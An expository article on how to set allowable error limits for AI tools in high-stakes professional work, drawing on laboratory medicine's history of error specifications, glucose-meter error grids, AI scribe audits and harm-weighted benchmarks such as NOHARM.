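# Setting allowable error specifications for AI in high-stakes professional work

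## What an error specification is and how laboratories came to set them

An error specification is a numerical limit on how often, or by how much, a system may be wrong in a given use. Medical laboratories have worked with such limits for about sixty years, because every blood test has some error and somebody has to decide how much is acceptable for patient care. Hospitals, law firms and other professional organisations now face a similar decision when they buy artificial intelligence (AI) tools, but most lack a comparable method.

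US rules require laboratories to take part in proficiency testing for many common tests. An outside programme sends the same samples to many laboratories and grades their answers against limits the laboratories know in advance. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency in charge, has confirmed in a memo that it updated those limits. According to ACHC's *CMS Changes to Proficiency Testing* (2024), a summary from a US accreditation body, a potassium result may now differ from the target by at most 0.3 millimoles per litre (mmol/L), where two large testing programmes had allowed 0.5. If the target is 4.0 and a laboratory reports 4.4, it now fails on that sample, though it would have passed under the older limit.

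A hospital that buys an AI tool usually has not set an allowable error rate for it. In 2024, 71% of US hospitals used predictive AI connected to their electronic health records. HIT Consultant (2025), citing federal figures, reports that 82% of hospitals evaluated their models for accuracy and 74% checked them for bias. But a hospital can measure a tool's accuracy without having decided what level would be too low to accept. Researchers cannot always supply that limit either. *Artificial intelligence in virtual fracture clinics*, a 2026 systematic review, lists acceptable error rates for systems that combine images and text as something research has yet to establish. Law firms choosing legal research tools also generally lack a set limit.

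### The vocabulary of error

Suppose a laboratory measures one blood sample five times. The true potassium level is 4.0 mmol/L, and the analyser returns 4.2, 4.3, 4.1, 4.2 and 4.2. The error of a result is its distance from the true value, so the reading of 4.3 has an error of 0.3. Bias is systematic error, which shifts results in the same direction each time. The five readings average 4.2, so the bias is +0.2. Imprecision is random error, the scatter of repeated results on the same sample. It is usually measured by the standard deviation, here about 0.07. Laboratories often divide the standard deviation by the mean to get the coefficient of variation (CV), which here is 0.07 / 4.2, or about 1.7%.

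The same fault can produce either kind of error. Elion Gerritzen explains that a factor makes results inaccurate if its effect stays constant, and imprecise if its effect varies between days, technicians or batches of chemicals. For example, a batch of reagent that gives high readings will bias every result for as long as the laboratory uses it. Over a year, some batches will give high readings and others low ones, so the same problem will look like scatter.

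Allowable total error (TEa) is the most that a single laboratory result may deviate from the true value, from all causes together. CLN's *Total Allowable Error (TEa)* (2021), a guide for working laboratories, describes it as a limit on bias and imprecision combined. Under a TEa of 0.3 mmol/L the reading of 4.3 just passes, and bias alone accounts for two thirds of the allowance. The limit is combined because a single measurement mixes the two kinds of error and nobody can separate them afterwards, as Panteghini, Ceriotti and colleagues point out in *Strategies to define performance specifications in laboratory medicine*. With repeated measurements, a laboratory can apply a limit on bias to the average and a limit on imprecision to the spread. All of these numerical requirements are called analytical performance specifications (APS).

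Many AI tools return a category instead of a quantity, so they need other measures. Sensitivity is the share of true cases a tool finds. If 100 of 1,000 X-rays show a fracture and the tool flags 90 of those, its sensitivity is 90%. Specificity is the share of non-cases it correctly clears. If it clears 855 of the other 900 X-rays, its specificity is 95%. The misclassification rate is the share of all cases it puts in the wrong category. Here that is 10 missed fractures plus 45 false alarms, or 5.5%. This rate also depends on how common fractures are among the X-rays. If half of them showed fractures, the same sensitivity and specificity would give a misclassification rate of 7.5%.

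Errors in measured quantities can also cause misclassification, because doctors act on cut-offs. Fasting glucose from 6.1 to 6.9 mmol/L counts as impaired, and a higher value suggests diabetes. If the true value is 6.8 and the laboratory reports 7.1, the error is under 5% but moves the person from the impaired range into the diabetic range.

All these counts require a reference standard, the answer treated as correct. For a potassium sample, it may be the value from a highly accurate reference method or the median of the participating laboratories' results. For an X-ray, it may be the judgment of three radiologists or the result of a later CT scan.

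### From Tonks's rule to the Stockholm hierarchy

Laboratories began to set error limits after they discovered how badly their results disagreed. In 1952 two London professors sent portions of one serum to laboratories across the United Kingdom for calcium analysis, and only half reported a result within the normal range. Studies in other countries showed similar disagreement.

The first widely known rule for how much disagreement to allow came from Canada. Tonks (1963), in *A study of the accuracy and precision of clinical chemistry determinations*, examined the work of 170 laboratories and proposed that the limits of error should not exceed a quarter of the normal range. Potassium in healthy adults runs from roughly 3.5 to 5.0 mmol/L, so the rule allows an error of about 0.38 mmol/L in either direction, which is between the old and new US limits. Elion Gerritzen notes that under this rule,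 biological variation is about twice analytical variation. A normal range spans about four standard deviations of the healthy population, two on each side of the mean, so a quarter of it equals one standard deviation. If the limits of error cover two standard deviations of the laboratory's own scatter on each side, the standard deviation of that scatter must be half that of the healthy population.

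The rule needs almost no data, but it offers no basis for choosing a quarter rather than a fifth, and it isn't based on how doctors use results. In 1968 Barnett derived limits from what clinicians considered a medically significant change. In 1970 Cotlove and colleagues derived them from measurements of how much the levels of substances in healthy people's blood vary over time. Tying limits to biological variation won support at the College of American Pathologists' 1976 conference on analytical goals in clinical chemistry.

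More proposals appeared over the next two decades, but they disagreed with one another, and laboratories did not necessarily use them. Westgard's *Quality Requirements and Standards* (1999) criticizes laboratories for choosing quality-control procedures arbitrarily, without considering what quality a test needed. It also reports that a leading journal did not begin advising researchers to compare a method's performance with documented specifications until 1999.

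A dispute over a draft international standard led more than 100 specialists from 27 countries to meet in Stockholm in April 1999. They agreed to rank the existing approaches instead of choosing one. The top level was evidence of how analytical performance affects patient outcomes in specific clinical settings. The second was evidence of its effect on clinical decisions in general, which could be estimated from biological variation or from clinicians' opinions. The third was published professional recommendations, the fourth was limits set by regulators and proficiency-testing organisers, and the fifth was the current state of the art. Laboratories were to use the highest level for which they had information, but many proficiency-testing schemes kept using the lowest, for which they already had data.

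### The Milan consensus

Fifteen years later the European Federation of Clinical Chemistry and Laboratory Medicine (EFLM) called a second conference, in Milan, to reconsider the ranking. The resulting consensus statement, *Defining analytical performance specifications* by Sandberg, Fraser and colleagues (2015), cut the five levels to three models. Clinicians' opinions, professional recommendations and regulatory limits were no longer separate levels. In *Applying the Milan models to setting analytical performance specifications*, Jones, Bell and colleagues argue that any limit an expert body recommends is always based, directly or indirectly, on one of the three models, which suggests that little was lost.

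The outcome-based model sets the limit according to how errors affect decisions and the people those decisions concern. Researchers can study that effect directly, by comparing how patients fare under tests of different quality, or indirectly, by simulating how many patients a given error would misclassify. According to the consensus statement, the model's advantage is that it deals with outcomes that matter to patients and society. Its main disadvantage is that it works only where the links between test, decision and outcome are straightforward and strong.

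The level of a substance in the blood varies even in a healthy person. The variation-based model sets the error limit so that the laboratory's measurement noise stays small compared with this natural variation. Its advantage is that specialists can apply it to most substances for which they can establish data on natural variation. But they must examine those data carefully, since illness, the interval between samples and the level of the substance can all distort them.

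The state-of-the-art model bases the limit on existing performance, either the best that is technically achievable or the level that a certain percentage of laboratories reaches. The data are readily available, but the performance laboratories can achieve may be unrelated to what patients need.

Under the consensus statement, outcomes and natural variation are preferable to the state of the art, but it is unclear whether this amounts to a ranking. Sandberg and colleagues describe a simplified hierarchy and call it desirable to use the highest possible model, yet they also hold that some models suit certain tests better than others. Two years later, Panteghini and colleagues wrote that the three models "do not necessarily constitute a hierarchy" and emphasized matching the model to the test.

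Whoever proposes a specification should also state its rationale, its source and the quality of the evidence behind it. This information matters as much as the models. For HbA1c, a blood test that reflects average glucose over the previous few months, CLN cites an allowable error of 9.4% derived from a trial of diabetes treatment, and 6% as the limit that the College of American Pathologists uses for grading. The new federal limit is 8%. A laboratory cannot tell from the percentages alone which of these limits protects patients and which describes what analysers can do.

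The other provision is that one test may need different limits for different uses. Sandberg and colleagues take blood glucose as their example. Specialists could set the limit for critical care by simulating the effect on patients, and the limit for people with type 1 diabetes who test themselves at home from clinical outcome studies. They could base a more general limit on natural variation. Jones and colleagues add the example of a rapid, approximate cortisol test, which helps doctors while they sample blood from the adrenal veins but is too crude to diagnose an excess of the hormone. They suggest that a laboratory apply the stricter limit when it cannot keep a test's uses separate. That suggestion would be demanding for a general-purpose AI model, which the same hospital might use to draft letters and to suggest diagnoses.

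The framework has lasted. Mauro Panteghini, EFLM president at the time of the Milan conference, recalled in a 2026 interview in EFLM's *EuroLabNews* that specialists who reviewed the three models in Prague in 2023 saw no need for a new consensus. He also conceded that documenting the evidence takes a lot of work and sometimes forces practical compromises, and that the field still needs more outcome-based studies.

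### Goals and requirements

An error limit can describe the performance users would like or the minimum they should accept. Jones and colleagues call the first a goal, which current technology may be unable to reach, and the second a requirement, which it can meet. They use sodium to illustrate the gap. The body keeps sodium so steady that limits based on its natural variation are extremely tight, and routine analysers generally miss even the most lenient grade of them. Such a limit is useful as a goal because it shows manufacturers where to improve. If a regulator enforced it as a requirement, most laboratories would fail and patients would not get a better test.

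Some differences between countries' limits also come from the purpose of the limits rather than from patients' needs. *Analytical Sigma metrics*, a review of quality tools for laboratories, gives chloride limits of 5% in the US, 3% in Australia at higher concentrations, and 8% in Germany. Schemes meant to educate laboratories tend to set tight limits because failure carries no penalty, while schemes that can punish laboratories set looser ones. Jones and colleagues therefore want every specification to have a stated aim, whether that is to catch severe failures, to keep existing quality from slipping, or to improve the whole field. An accuracy target for an AI tool needs a stated aim too, since "95%" could be the level a vendor hopes to reach or the minimum a hospital will accept.

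### Decision support and AI that acts alone

The last distinction is between decision support and AI that acts alone, or autonomously. Decision support gives information or a recommendation to a professional, who then decides. An AI acts autonomously when its output takes effect without a professional reviewing that case, as when software gives a diagnosis directly to the patient.

*Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), excludes some support software from regulation as a medical device. To qualify, the software must work from medical information such as symptoms and test results, and must not analyse images or signals. It must also support a health professional's decision and let that professional independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they need not rely primarily on the software. The FDA reads "support"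 to mean that the software may inform or influence a professional's judgement but is not meant to "replace or direct" it. A program that proposes possible diagnoses for a doctor to review and finalise can qualify, but one that predicts a cardiovascular event within the next 24 hours is still regulated as a device.

The legal category of decision support is narrower than the everyday one. Software that marks suspicious spots on a scan is a device under these rules even if a radiologist checks every image, though in everyday terms it supports a decision. The everyday sense is more useful for setting error limits because it makes clear whose errors reach the patient. If an AI acts alone, its mistakes reach the patient directly, whereas a professional reviewing its output will catch some mistakes and miss others, so the limit has to account for the reviewer.

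Some researchers already allow more error when a human checks the work. *The economics of accuracy for medical reasoning with large language models*, a 2026 study, gives a minimum accuracy of about 60 to 70% for drafts that a clinician must review and about 75 to 85% for tools that find evidence for a clinician. The lower minimum for drafts is plausible if the clinician reads every one. The researchers acknowledge that they have no data behind these thresholds, which they offer as illustrations, and they leave each institution to set its own with clinical oversight.

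## Deciding what counts as an AI error

A limit of "no more than 5% errors" is incomplete until the people setting it have made four decisions. They must choose what unit to count, such as a claim, a document, a case or a patient, and what reference standard to compare the output with. They must also choose a severity scale, so that a misspelt name does not count as much as a wrong dose, and decide whether an omission is an error. Laboratories can usually take these points for granted because a potassium result is a single number with a single target. For an AI tool that writes a two-page summary, each decision can change the error rate severalfold.

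The measured error rate depends arithmetically on the unit used to count errors. If an AI tool drafts a legal brief with 40 citations and invents one, the error rate is 2.5% per citation and 100% per brief. Or suppose a tool writes documents of 30 statements, and each statement independently has a 1% chance of being wrong. Then 1 − 0.99³⁰, or about 26%, of documents will contain at least one error. A patient with ten such documents on file has about a 95% chance of an error somewhere in the record. A sensible unit is the piece of work that somebody acts on or signs. For a clinical note, that is the whole note, since the next doctor may rely on any line of it.

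### A census of three AI scribes

An AI scribe listens to a consultation and drafts the clinical note, which the clinician then signs. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) ran the same 142 consultations through three commercial scribes, labelled A, B and C, in *One note in three*. The set consisted of 57 recorded UK primary-care consultations with actors as patients, 45 simulated US outpatient visits and 40 scenarios that the researchers wrote. Scribe A wrote two notes per consultation, and the three scribes produced 565 notes in all.

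The researchers used AI models to find the errors. One model reviewed every note twelve times, proposed 13,678 possible errors, and rated 5,898 of them important enough to examine further. Two models from different developers then compared each of these with the full transcript. The researchers told both models to reject a possible error if there was any defensible reason to, and a third model decided when they disagreed. The panel upheld 618 errors in 177 of the 565 notes (31.3%). One note halved the maximum dose of paracetamol. Another recorded an aspirin allergy, although the patient's answer to the allergy question was inaudible. Two of the scribes described physical examinations that could not have happened because the consultations were by telephone.

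Two clinicians checked samples of the findings. One, an author of the study, upheld 20 of 21, and the other, who was independent, upheld 12 of 12. The researchers had also mixed in 13 possible errors that the panel had rejected, without identifying them to the clinicians, who judged all 13 genuine too. Either the panel was stricter than practising clinicians, or the clinicians tended to accept whatever they were shown. Fox and colleagues acknowledge that their design cannot determine which.

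They then tested how much the count depended on the reviewer. They gave 115 of the notes, with 1,295 possible errors, back to the stricter of the two models and told it this time to keep anything a reasonable reviewer would want corrected before the note entered the record, even if the point was minor or arguable. The notes, transcripts and model settings stayed the same.

| Review standard | Possible errors upheld | Notes flagged |
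|---|---|---|
| Stricter model alone, told to reject where defensible | 9.3% | 27.8% |
| Milder model alone, same instruction | 17.8% | 54.8% |
| Both models, with a third to break ties | 10.3% | 27.8% |
| Stricter model alone, told to keep anything worth correcting | 79.0% | 96.5% |

The new instruction alone raised the share of notes with an error from about 28% to 97%. If a hospital required that no more than 30% of notes contain an error, this sample would pass or fail depending on one paragraph of instructions to the reviewer. The instruction also affected how the products compared. The share of possible errors upheld differed 4.5-fold between the scribes under the strict panel but only 1.2-fold under the lenient instruction, which also reversed the order of B and C. Fox and colleagues say that neither error rate is the true one, and they advise buyers to ask vendors how they counted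 errors as well as how many they found.

The 31.3% figure has other limits. The scribes had no patient records, which in a hospital might have supplied names and dates. Excluding invented identities and dates lowers the figure to 24.8%. The study didn't compare the scribes' notes with notes written by clinicians, so it doesn't show whether scribes make more errors than doctors do. The researchers also sell evaluation software, though they used none of it in the study and have published their prompts and findings.

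The error count here also depends on the unit. Several passes could find the same mistake, so the 618 findings may represent only about 265 distinct errors. Fox and colleagues also cite a study by researchers with ties to a vendor, in which doctors found invented content in 1.47% of the sentences in AI-written notes. Because a note has many sentences, this rate and the rate of one note in three could describe scribes of similar quality.

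### Counting what is missing

Omissions are harder to count than false statements because a reviewer has to know what the output should have contained, and reviewers can disagree about that. Omissions make up 23% of errors in the census, compared with between 54% and 86% in the scribe audits that Fox and colleagues compare with their own.

This doesn't mean the three scribes left out less. The panel upheld 24.6% of possible fabrications but only 6.1% of possible omissions. A reviewer can check a fabrication against the transcript, but has to judge whether an omitted fact was needed in the note. The panel also excused an omission if the fact appeared anywhere in the note, even outside the section where a doctor would look for it. This explained 10 of the 40 rejected omissions that the researchers examined. Most of the gap disappeared when they counted notes instead of errors. They found an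 omission in 15.4% of notes, compared with 18% in an earlier pilot in which physicians reviewed their own AI-drafted notes.

If omissions don't count as errors, a tool can lower its error count by writing less, since a shorter note has fewer statements that can be wrong. But counting them makes automated checking much less reliable. Fox and colleagues report a companion experiment in which AI models tried to tell faulty notes from clean ones, on a measure where 0.5 is chance. The models scored 0.79 to 0.94 when the fault was added or altered content, and 0.50 to 0.63 when something was missing. An automated audit could therefore report few omissions because it cannot detect them.

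### Error grids for glucose meters

Diabetes specialists have graded measurement errors by their consequences since the 1980s. Suppose a glucose meter reads 84 milligrams per decilitre (mg/dL) when the true value is 60, and later reads 280 when the true value is 200. Both readings are 40% too high. The first hides a dangerous low, so the user may not take the sugar they need. The second overstates a high that the user would have treated anyway.

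An error grid is a chart of measured against true glucose, divided into zones according to what each error would lead someone to do. Clarke and colleagues proposed the best-known one in 1987. The review *Noninvasive Glucose Sensing In Vivo* describes its zones as follows:

- Zone A: the reading is within 20% of the true value.
- Zone B: the error is larger but would not lead to wrong treatment.
- Zone C: the error would lead to unnecessary treatment.
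- Zone D: the reading looks healthy when the true value is dangerously high or low.
- Zone E: the reading shows high glucose as low, or low as high.

The reading of 84 falls in zone D and the reading of 280 in zone B.

*The surveillance error grid* (2014) states that the older grids reflected outdated medical practice, and it introduced a replacement based on a survey of 206 diabetes clinicians. *Computing the Surveillance Error Grid Analysis* (Kovatchev, Wakeman and Breton, 2014) explains the calculation. Each clinician gave the glucose ranges in which they would take each of five actions, from emergency treatment for low glucose to emergency treatment for high glucose. They then rated the danger of acting on a wrong reading, from 0 (none) to 4 (extreme). The developers averaged the answers for every pair of true and measured values from 20 to 600 mg/dL, which gave 337,561 risk scores. The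 zones therefore summarise clinicians' opinions about danger and were not derived from patient outcomes.

A limit can combine the size of errors with their severity. *Accuracy and validation of a point-of-care blood glucose monitoring system* describes the international standard for home glucose meters, which has two parts. First, 95% of readings must fall within 15 mg/dL of the reference value when that value is below 100 mg/dL, and within 15% of it otherwise. Second, 99% of readings must fall in zones A and B of a later grid, which Parkes and colleagues published in 2000. The first part controls everyday accuracy, and the second limits dangerous errors among the remaining 5%. Kovatchev and colleagues suggest also counting any reading in the "great" or "extreme" risk range as a failure for regulators to examine.

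The error rate also depends on how severe a deviation must be to count as an error. *Accuracy of a novel calibratable real-time continuous glucose monitoring device* compares two wearable sensors. One had 99.1% of its readings in zones A and B and the other had 99.4%, so a limit on the two zones together would hardly distinguish them. In zone A alone, the figures were 70% and 88%.

Different patients also need different grids. UK specialists drew up *The hypoglycaemia error grid* for children with congenital hyperinsulinism, a disorder that causes repeated low glucose. *Evaluation of commercial point-of-care glucometers for detection and monitoring of neonatal hypoglycemia* points out that newborns have no grid of their own, so the existing ones may misjudge the accuracy newborns need. *The Diabetes Technology Society Error Grid and Trend Accuracy Matrix* (Klonoff, Freckmann and colleagues,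 2024) revised the general grid again with 89 experts. The severity of an AI tool's errors similarly depends on what the tool is used for. *AI Mismatches* (Saxena, Jung and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of speech recognition, where moderate accuracy is enough for voicemail but not for court transcripts.

### Grading AI advice by potential harm

The closest equivalent for medical AI is NOHARM, a benchmark described in *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025). The researchers built it from 100 cases, across ten specialties, in which a primary care doctor had asked a specialist for written advice. They also made ten variants of each case by changing details that should not affect the answer.

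For these cases they assembled 4,249 actions a doctor might take, such as ordering a scan or starting a drug. Three physicians rated each action from 1 to 9. A rating of 7 or more means a doctor should take the action, so leaving it out is an error. A rating of 3 or less means recommending it is an error. For actions rated in between, neither recommending the action nor leaving it out is an error. Errors are more severe the further the rating is from the midpoint, so leaving out an action rated 9 is a severe error, while leaving out one rated 7 is mild. An error counts as severe only if all three physicians rated it as severe. Otherwise it drops one level, which reduces the number of severe errors.

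Wu and colleagues tested 20 language models and four clinical tools that search medical references before answering. The systems made potentially severe errors in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, with the clinical tools having the lowest rates. More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions. The researchers also scored an imaginary adviser who recommended nothing, and found that this could have caused severe harm in 37% of cases, though the adviser would have made no errors if omissions didn't count.

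These percentages measure agreement with a list of actions, and Wu and colleagues warn against reading them as rates of harm to real patients. The strict grading often counted an action as missing when the answer implied it without stating it. Many omissions concerned counselling and follow-up, which a doctor might well have added.

The benchmark's overall score gives a mild error a weight of 1, a moderate error 8 and a severe error 24. The researchers chose these weights because they kept the ranking of the systems stable. That is reasonable for ranking systems, but it doesn't establish that a severe error is 24 times as bad for a patient as a mild one. A hospital that used the weights to set an error limit would need to justify them separately.

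An AI grader did the scoring. Its agreement with physicians was 0.80 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, about the same as physicians' agreement with one another (0.78). That result may not carry over to other graders. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) cites a study of advice on child patients in which AI graders agreed with physicians on a graded safety scale. When asked for a pass or fail, the same graders passed 89% to 100% of the answers that physicians had rated unsafe. *No-Harm-Jury* (2026), another project for grading medical answers by harm, cites a finding that AI models barely agreed with one another on absolute scores.

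*PRBench* (Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues, 2025) is a similar benchmark for law and finance. For it, 182 professionals wrote 1,100 tasks and 19,356 grading criteria weighted from −10 to +10. Essential points carry +8 to +10, so an answer that omits one loses a large part of its score. Errors that make an answer invalid, harmful or unethical carry −8 to −10. Because the points are added together, good material elsewhere in an answer can offset a very serious error in the score, though it would not protect a client who acted on that error.

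### Two tools with the same error rate

In a hypothetical test, a law firm compares two AI tools that summarise commercial leases. Each tool summarises 1,000 leases and makes one error in each of 50 summaries, so they tie with a raw error rate of 5%. The firm then sorts the errors by severity and applies the NOHARM weights.

| Severity | Typical error | Weight | Tool A | Tool B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
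| Mild | Wrong clause number | 1 | 10 | 37 |
| Moderate | Service charge understated | 8 | 38 | 3 |
| Severe | Renewal deadline left out | 24 | 2 | 10 |
| Total errors | | | 50 | 50 |
| Weighted total | | | 362 | 301 |

Tool B now scores better because most of its errors are trivial, but it leaves out five times as many renewal deadlines as Tool A, and a client who misses one may lose the premises. If the firm raises the weight of a severe error from 24 to 50, the totals become 414 for A and 561 for B, which makes A the better tool. The two tools tie at a weight of about 32, so the firm has to decide whether losing the premises is more than 32 times as bad as a wrong clause number. Most clients would presumably say that it is.

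The firm could avoid choosing an exact weight by setting a separate limit on severe errors, as the glucose meter standard does. If the limit is 5 severe errors per 1,000 leases, tool A passes and tool B fails whatever the weights are. This seems safer for high-stakes work, because trivial successes can't make up for a severe failure.

### When experts disagree about the right answer

All of these counts depend on somebody knowing the right answer. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, studied a large set of AI health answers that physicians had graded against written criteria. In 22.5% of cases, physicians grading the same answer against the same criterion disagreed about whether it passed.

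The usual remedy is adjudication, in which a further expert or a panel settles the disputed cases. *Agentic clinical reasoning over longitudinal myeloma records* (2026) used it in testing an AI system that answers questions about cancer patients' records. Experts agreed directly on the answers to 326 of 500 questions. Adjudication settled another 143, and the researchers excluded the last 31, nearly all because both experts had declined to answer. Most of the settled disputes were superficial, since the two answers were interchangeable in 39% of them and the difference had no clinical importance in another 36%. Only 8%, about 12 questions, involved a clinically significant disagreement.

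Adjudication worked well there because the answers were mostly in the records. But excluding questions means the error rate covers only those that experts could settle, and in daily use people will also ask the tool questions that experts can't settle.

Evaluators could also reduce disagreement among physicians by writing fuller, clearer cases, though probably not by much. Borgohain and Mariathas found that missing context or ambiguous wording more than doubled the odds that physicians would disagree, while genuine medical uncertainty made no difference. But these flaws in the cases explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement.

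Adjudication cannot resolve a difference in values or clinical approach. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) asked three psychiatrists to rate 360 AI responses to mental health messages, using shared instructions. Their agreement ranged from 0.09 to 0.30 on a scale where researchers usually want at least 0.40, and it was lowest for responses about suicide and self-harm. In interviews, the psychiatrists gave consistent reasons for their ratings but had different priorities: safety, keeping the person engaged, or the person's cultural background. A fourth psychiatrist with a casting vote would only favor one of these approaches, and an average of the scores might match none of them. The study had only three raters, so it cannot show how common such disagreements are, but it shows that they can occur on the questions where errors matter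 most.

Even a settled answer is an expert opinion. *What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?* (2026) discusses bone marrow cells, which trained pathologists classify differently often enough to change some diagnoses. An AI tool that matches their labels 94% of the time is not necessarily right about 94% of patients, and a majority vote hides how divided the experts were. In *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation* (2026), the researchers doubted the original labels on a set of X-rays, so a radiologist and two trainees graded the images again. The researchers called the new labels "a competing expert reference, not a demonstrated improvement" and ran their statistical models under both sets.

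*How to Evaluate Medical AI* (2025) found that experts often differ more from one another than AI models differ from the experts' consensus, so it proposes comparing a tool with the range of expert opinions instead of a single answer. This is fairer to the tool, but one careless expert can widen the range enough that a real mistake falls within it. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* separates questions whose answers can be established by adjudication from those on which clinicians can disagree for good reasons, such as whether a note is complete enough. Evaluators can report sensitivity and specificity for the first kind, but should record the clinicians' disagreement on the second. Without a reference standard fixed in advance, they can report only how often the grader and the clinicians agree. A hospital could therefore set a maximum error rate for recorded drug doses,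 but for replies to suicidal patients it may only be able to limit how often its own clinicians object.

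## Limits based on outcomes

To set an outcome-based limit, people first choose how many wrong decisions or injured patients they will accept, then work back to the largest error that would keep the total within that number. The Milan consensus calls the direct method, trials on patients, model 1a, and the indirect method, simulation or decision analysis, model 1b. Almost all published outcome-based limits come from model 1b, because there are few direct trials for this purpose.

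### Why direct trials are rare

Glucose control in intensive care shows how hard it is to trace patients' outcomes back to measurement error. In 2001 a team in Leuven, Belgium, reported that using insulin to keep surgical patients' glucose between 80 and 110 mg/dL cut deaths in intensive care by 42%. Hospitals in much of the world quickly adopted this protocol, called tight glycaemic control (Paxton, 2011, *Too far, too fast on ICU TGC?*). But in 2009 a large international trial, NICE-SUGAR, found more deaths and more severe hypoglycaemia (dangerously low glucose) under tight control.

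Inaccurate meters are one possible explanation. The Leuven team measured glucose with blood gas analysers, while units in the later trial used a mix of analysers and less accurate handheld meters. If a meter reads too high, a nurse gives too much insulin. But the two trials also differed in how staff gave insulin and how high they let glucose rise in the comparison group, so nobody can tell from them how much of the difference the meters caused.

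To find out, researchers would have to assign half their patients to meters and half to analysers. Mitchell Scott, a clinical chemist at Washington University, told Paxton that the effects would be small and the numbers of patients very large. It might also be unethical to use a meter when a better analyser was nearby. By a rough calculation, a trial would need about 25,000 patients in each group to have the conventional 80% chance of detecting a fall in deaths from 20% to 19% due to better measurement. The trial would also compare only two levels of accuracy, but to set a limit researchers need to know where between them the harm begins.

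A hospital could probably randomise patients between two versions of an AI tool more easily than between two machines. The trial would still need as many patients, and the vendor might replace both versions before it ended.

### How a simulation works

Simulations avoid these problems because the patients are imaginary. Most published ones have the same three steps.

First, the researchers assign each imaginary patient a true value, usually drawn from real hospital data. Second, they add error to get the value a laboratory would have reported:

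measured value = true value × (1 + bias + CV × z)

Bias and CV are fractions here, and z is a random number from a normal distribution, usually between −2 and 2. If the true glucose is 200 mg/dL, the bias 2%, the CV 5% and z is 1.2, the measured value is 200 × (1 + 0.02 + 0.06) = 216. Third, the researchers compare the decision a doctor would make on the measured value with the decision on the true one. They count how often the two decisions differ and, if they can, estimate the effect on the patient. They repeat this thousands of times for each combination of bias and CV, then look for the largest errors at which the count is still acceptable.

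The "true" values in the first step are generally laboratory results, which have their own errors. In the third step, most researchers examine how decisions change but not how those changes affect patients. For an AI tool that returns a category, sensitivity and specificity replace bias and CV in the second step.

### Glucose meters and insulin doses

In 2001 Boyd and Bruns simulated patients who receive insulin on a sliding scale, a table that gives a dose for each band of glucose values. They drew true glucose values between 150 and 450 mg/dL, added bias and imprecision, and checked whether the measured value still led to the right dose. With a total error of 5%, 8% to 23% of doses were wrong, rising to 16% to 45% with a total error of 10%. To get the dose right 95% of the time, a meter needed both bias and imprecision (CV) below 1% or 2%, depending on the patients' average glucose and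 the dosing table.

A small meter error can change the dose for many patients because many are close to the edge of a dosing band. Suppose the bands are 50 mg/dL wide and a meter reads 5% too high. Around 200 mg/dL, the error is 10 mg/dL, so every patient within 10 mg/dL of the upper edge gets the next dose up. If patients are spread evenly across the band, that is 10 out of every 50, or 20%. To reduce the share to 5%, the error must fall to 2.5 mg/dL, or a little over 1%. The limit therefore depends heavily on the dosing table. If the hospital doubled the width of the bands, it could allow twice the error by this measure, although each wrong dose would probably be further from the right one.

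Karon, Boyd and Klee (2010), in *Glucose Meter Performance Criteria for Tight Glycemic Control Estimated by Simulation Modeling*, returned to the question for intensive care. They used 29,920 glucose values from patients under tight control at one institution and two simulation models. They assumed an allowable total error (TEa) of 10%, 15% or 20%, the last being roughly what the international standard for meters then permitted. They also sorted the mistakes by size, according to how many dose categories separated the intended dose from the one given. Westgard, in *Getting a better grip on Glucose Meter Quality*, reports these rates:

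| Allowable total error | Doses wrong by two categories | Doses wrong by three or more |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 6.1% | 0.3% |
| 15% | 2% | 0.02% |
| 10% | 0.2% | None |

Mistakes of one category were common at every level. Karon and colleagues focused on mistakes of three or more categories, which are the most likely to cause hypoglycaemia, and concluded that a meter accurate to within 15% was unlikely to produce them. They thought a 10% limit would reduce two-category mistakes, but they didn't know how much harm those mistakes did.

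Whether 0.02% is rare enough depends on how often a unit measures. A 20-bed unit that tests every patient hourly makes 480 measurements a day. At a TEa of 20%, it would make one or two of the largest dosing mistakes a day. At 15%, it would make about one every ten days, but still nine or ten two-category mistakes a day.

Boyd worked on both studies, but the first points to a limit of 1% or 2% and the second to 15%. The first limit applies to bias and CV separately and the second to total error, so the figures are not directly comparable. A large gap remains even so, because a meter with no bias could have a CV of about 7.5% and still keep 95% of its readings within 15%. Most of the gap probably exists because the studies aimed to prevent different mistakes. Boyd and Bruns's strict figure is for getting the dose exactly right, while Karon and colleagues accepted small mistakes and tried to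 exclude dangerous ones.

For an AI tool, this choice could matter more than the quality of the simulation. A hospital that wants a drafting tool never to change a prescribed dose will set a far stricter limit than one that wants it never to change a dose enough to injure someone.

### From wrong doses to patients

Counting wrong doses leaves out what happens to the patient afterwards. *Clinical Impact of Blood Glucose Monitoring Accuracy* (Campos-Náñez, Fortwaengler and Breton, 2017) also simulated those outcomes. It modelled 43 commercial glucose meters from published accuracy data and gave each to the same 100 simulated adults with type 1 diabetes who used insulin pumps. For 30 days, the adults ate meals, tested their glucose, took insulin and treated low blood glucose, in patterns based on records from 56 real people. Each adult had the same meals and chance events with every meter, so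 any difference in outcome came from the meter.

Three of the results show how the kind of error matters:

| Meter | Average bias (mg/dL) | HbA1c | Severe hypoglycaemia, events per six months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error-free | 0 | 8.8% | 1.4 |
| Reads high | +23.6 | 8.4% | 2.3 |
| Reads low | −21.9 | 9.2% | 1.0 |

People whose meter read high took more insulin, so their average glucose fell but they had more dangerous lows. People whose meter read low had fewer dangerous lows than those with a perfect meter, but their average glucose was higher, which damages the body over years. Random error had little effect on the average but increased the number of severe lows.

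A regulator could cap the extra episodes of hypoglycaemia a meter may cause, then use these results to work out how much error to allow. But it would first have to decide how to weigh severe hypoglycaemia today against damage in twenty years, which no simulation can settle. The study also has weaknesses. Campos-Náñez and colleagues estimated severe hypoglycaemia with a formula instead of simulating it, and one of them worked for Roche, which makes glucose meters.

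### Why HbA1c has so many limits

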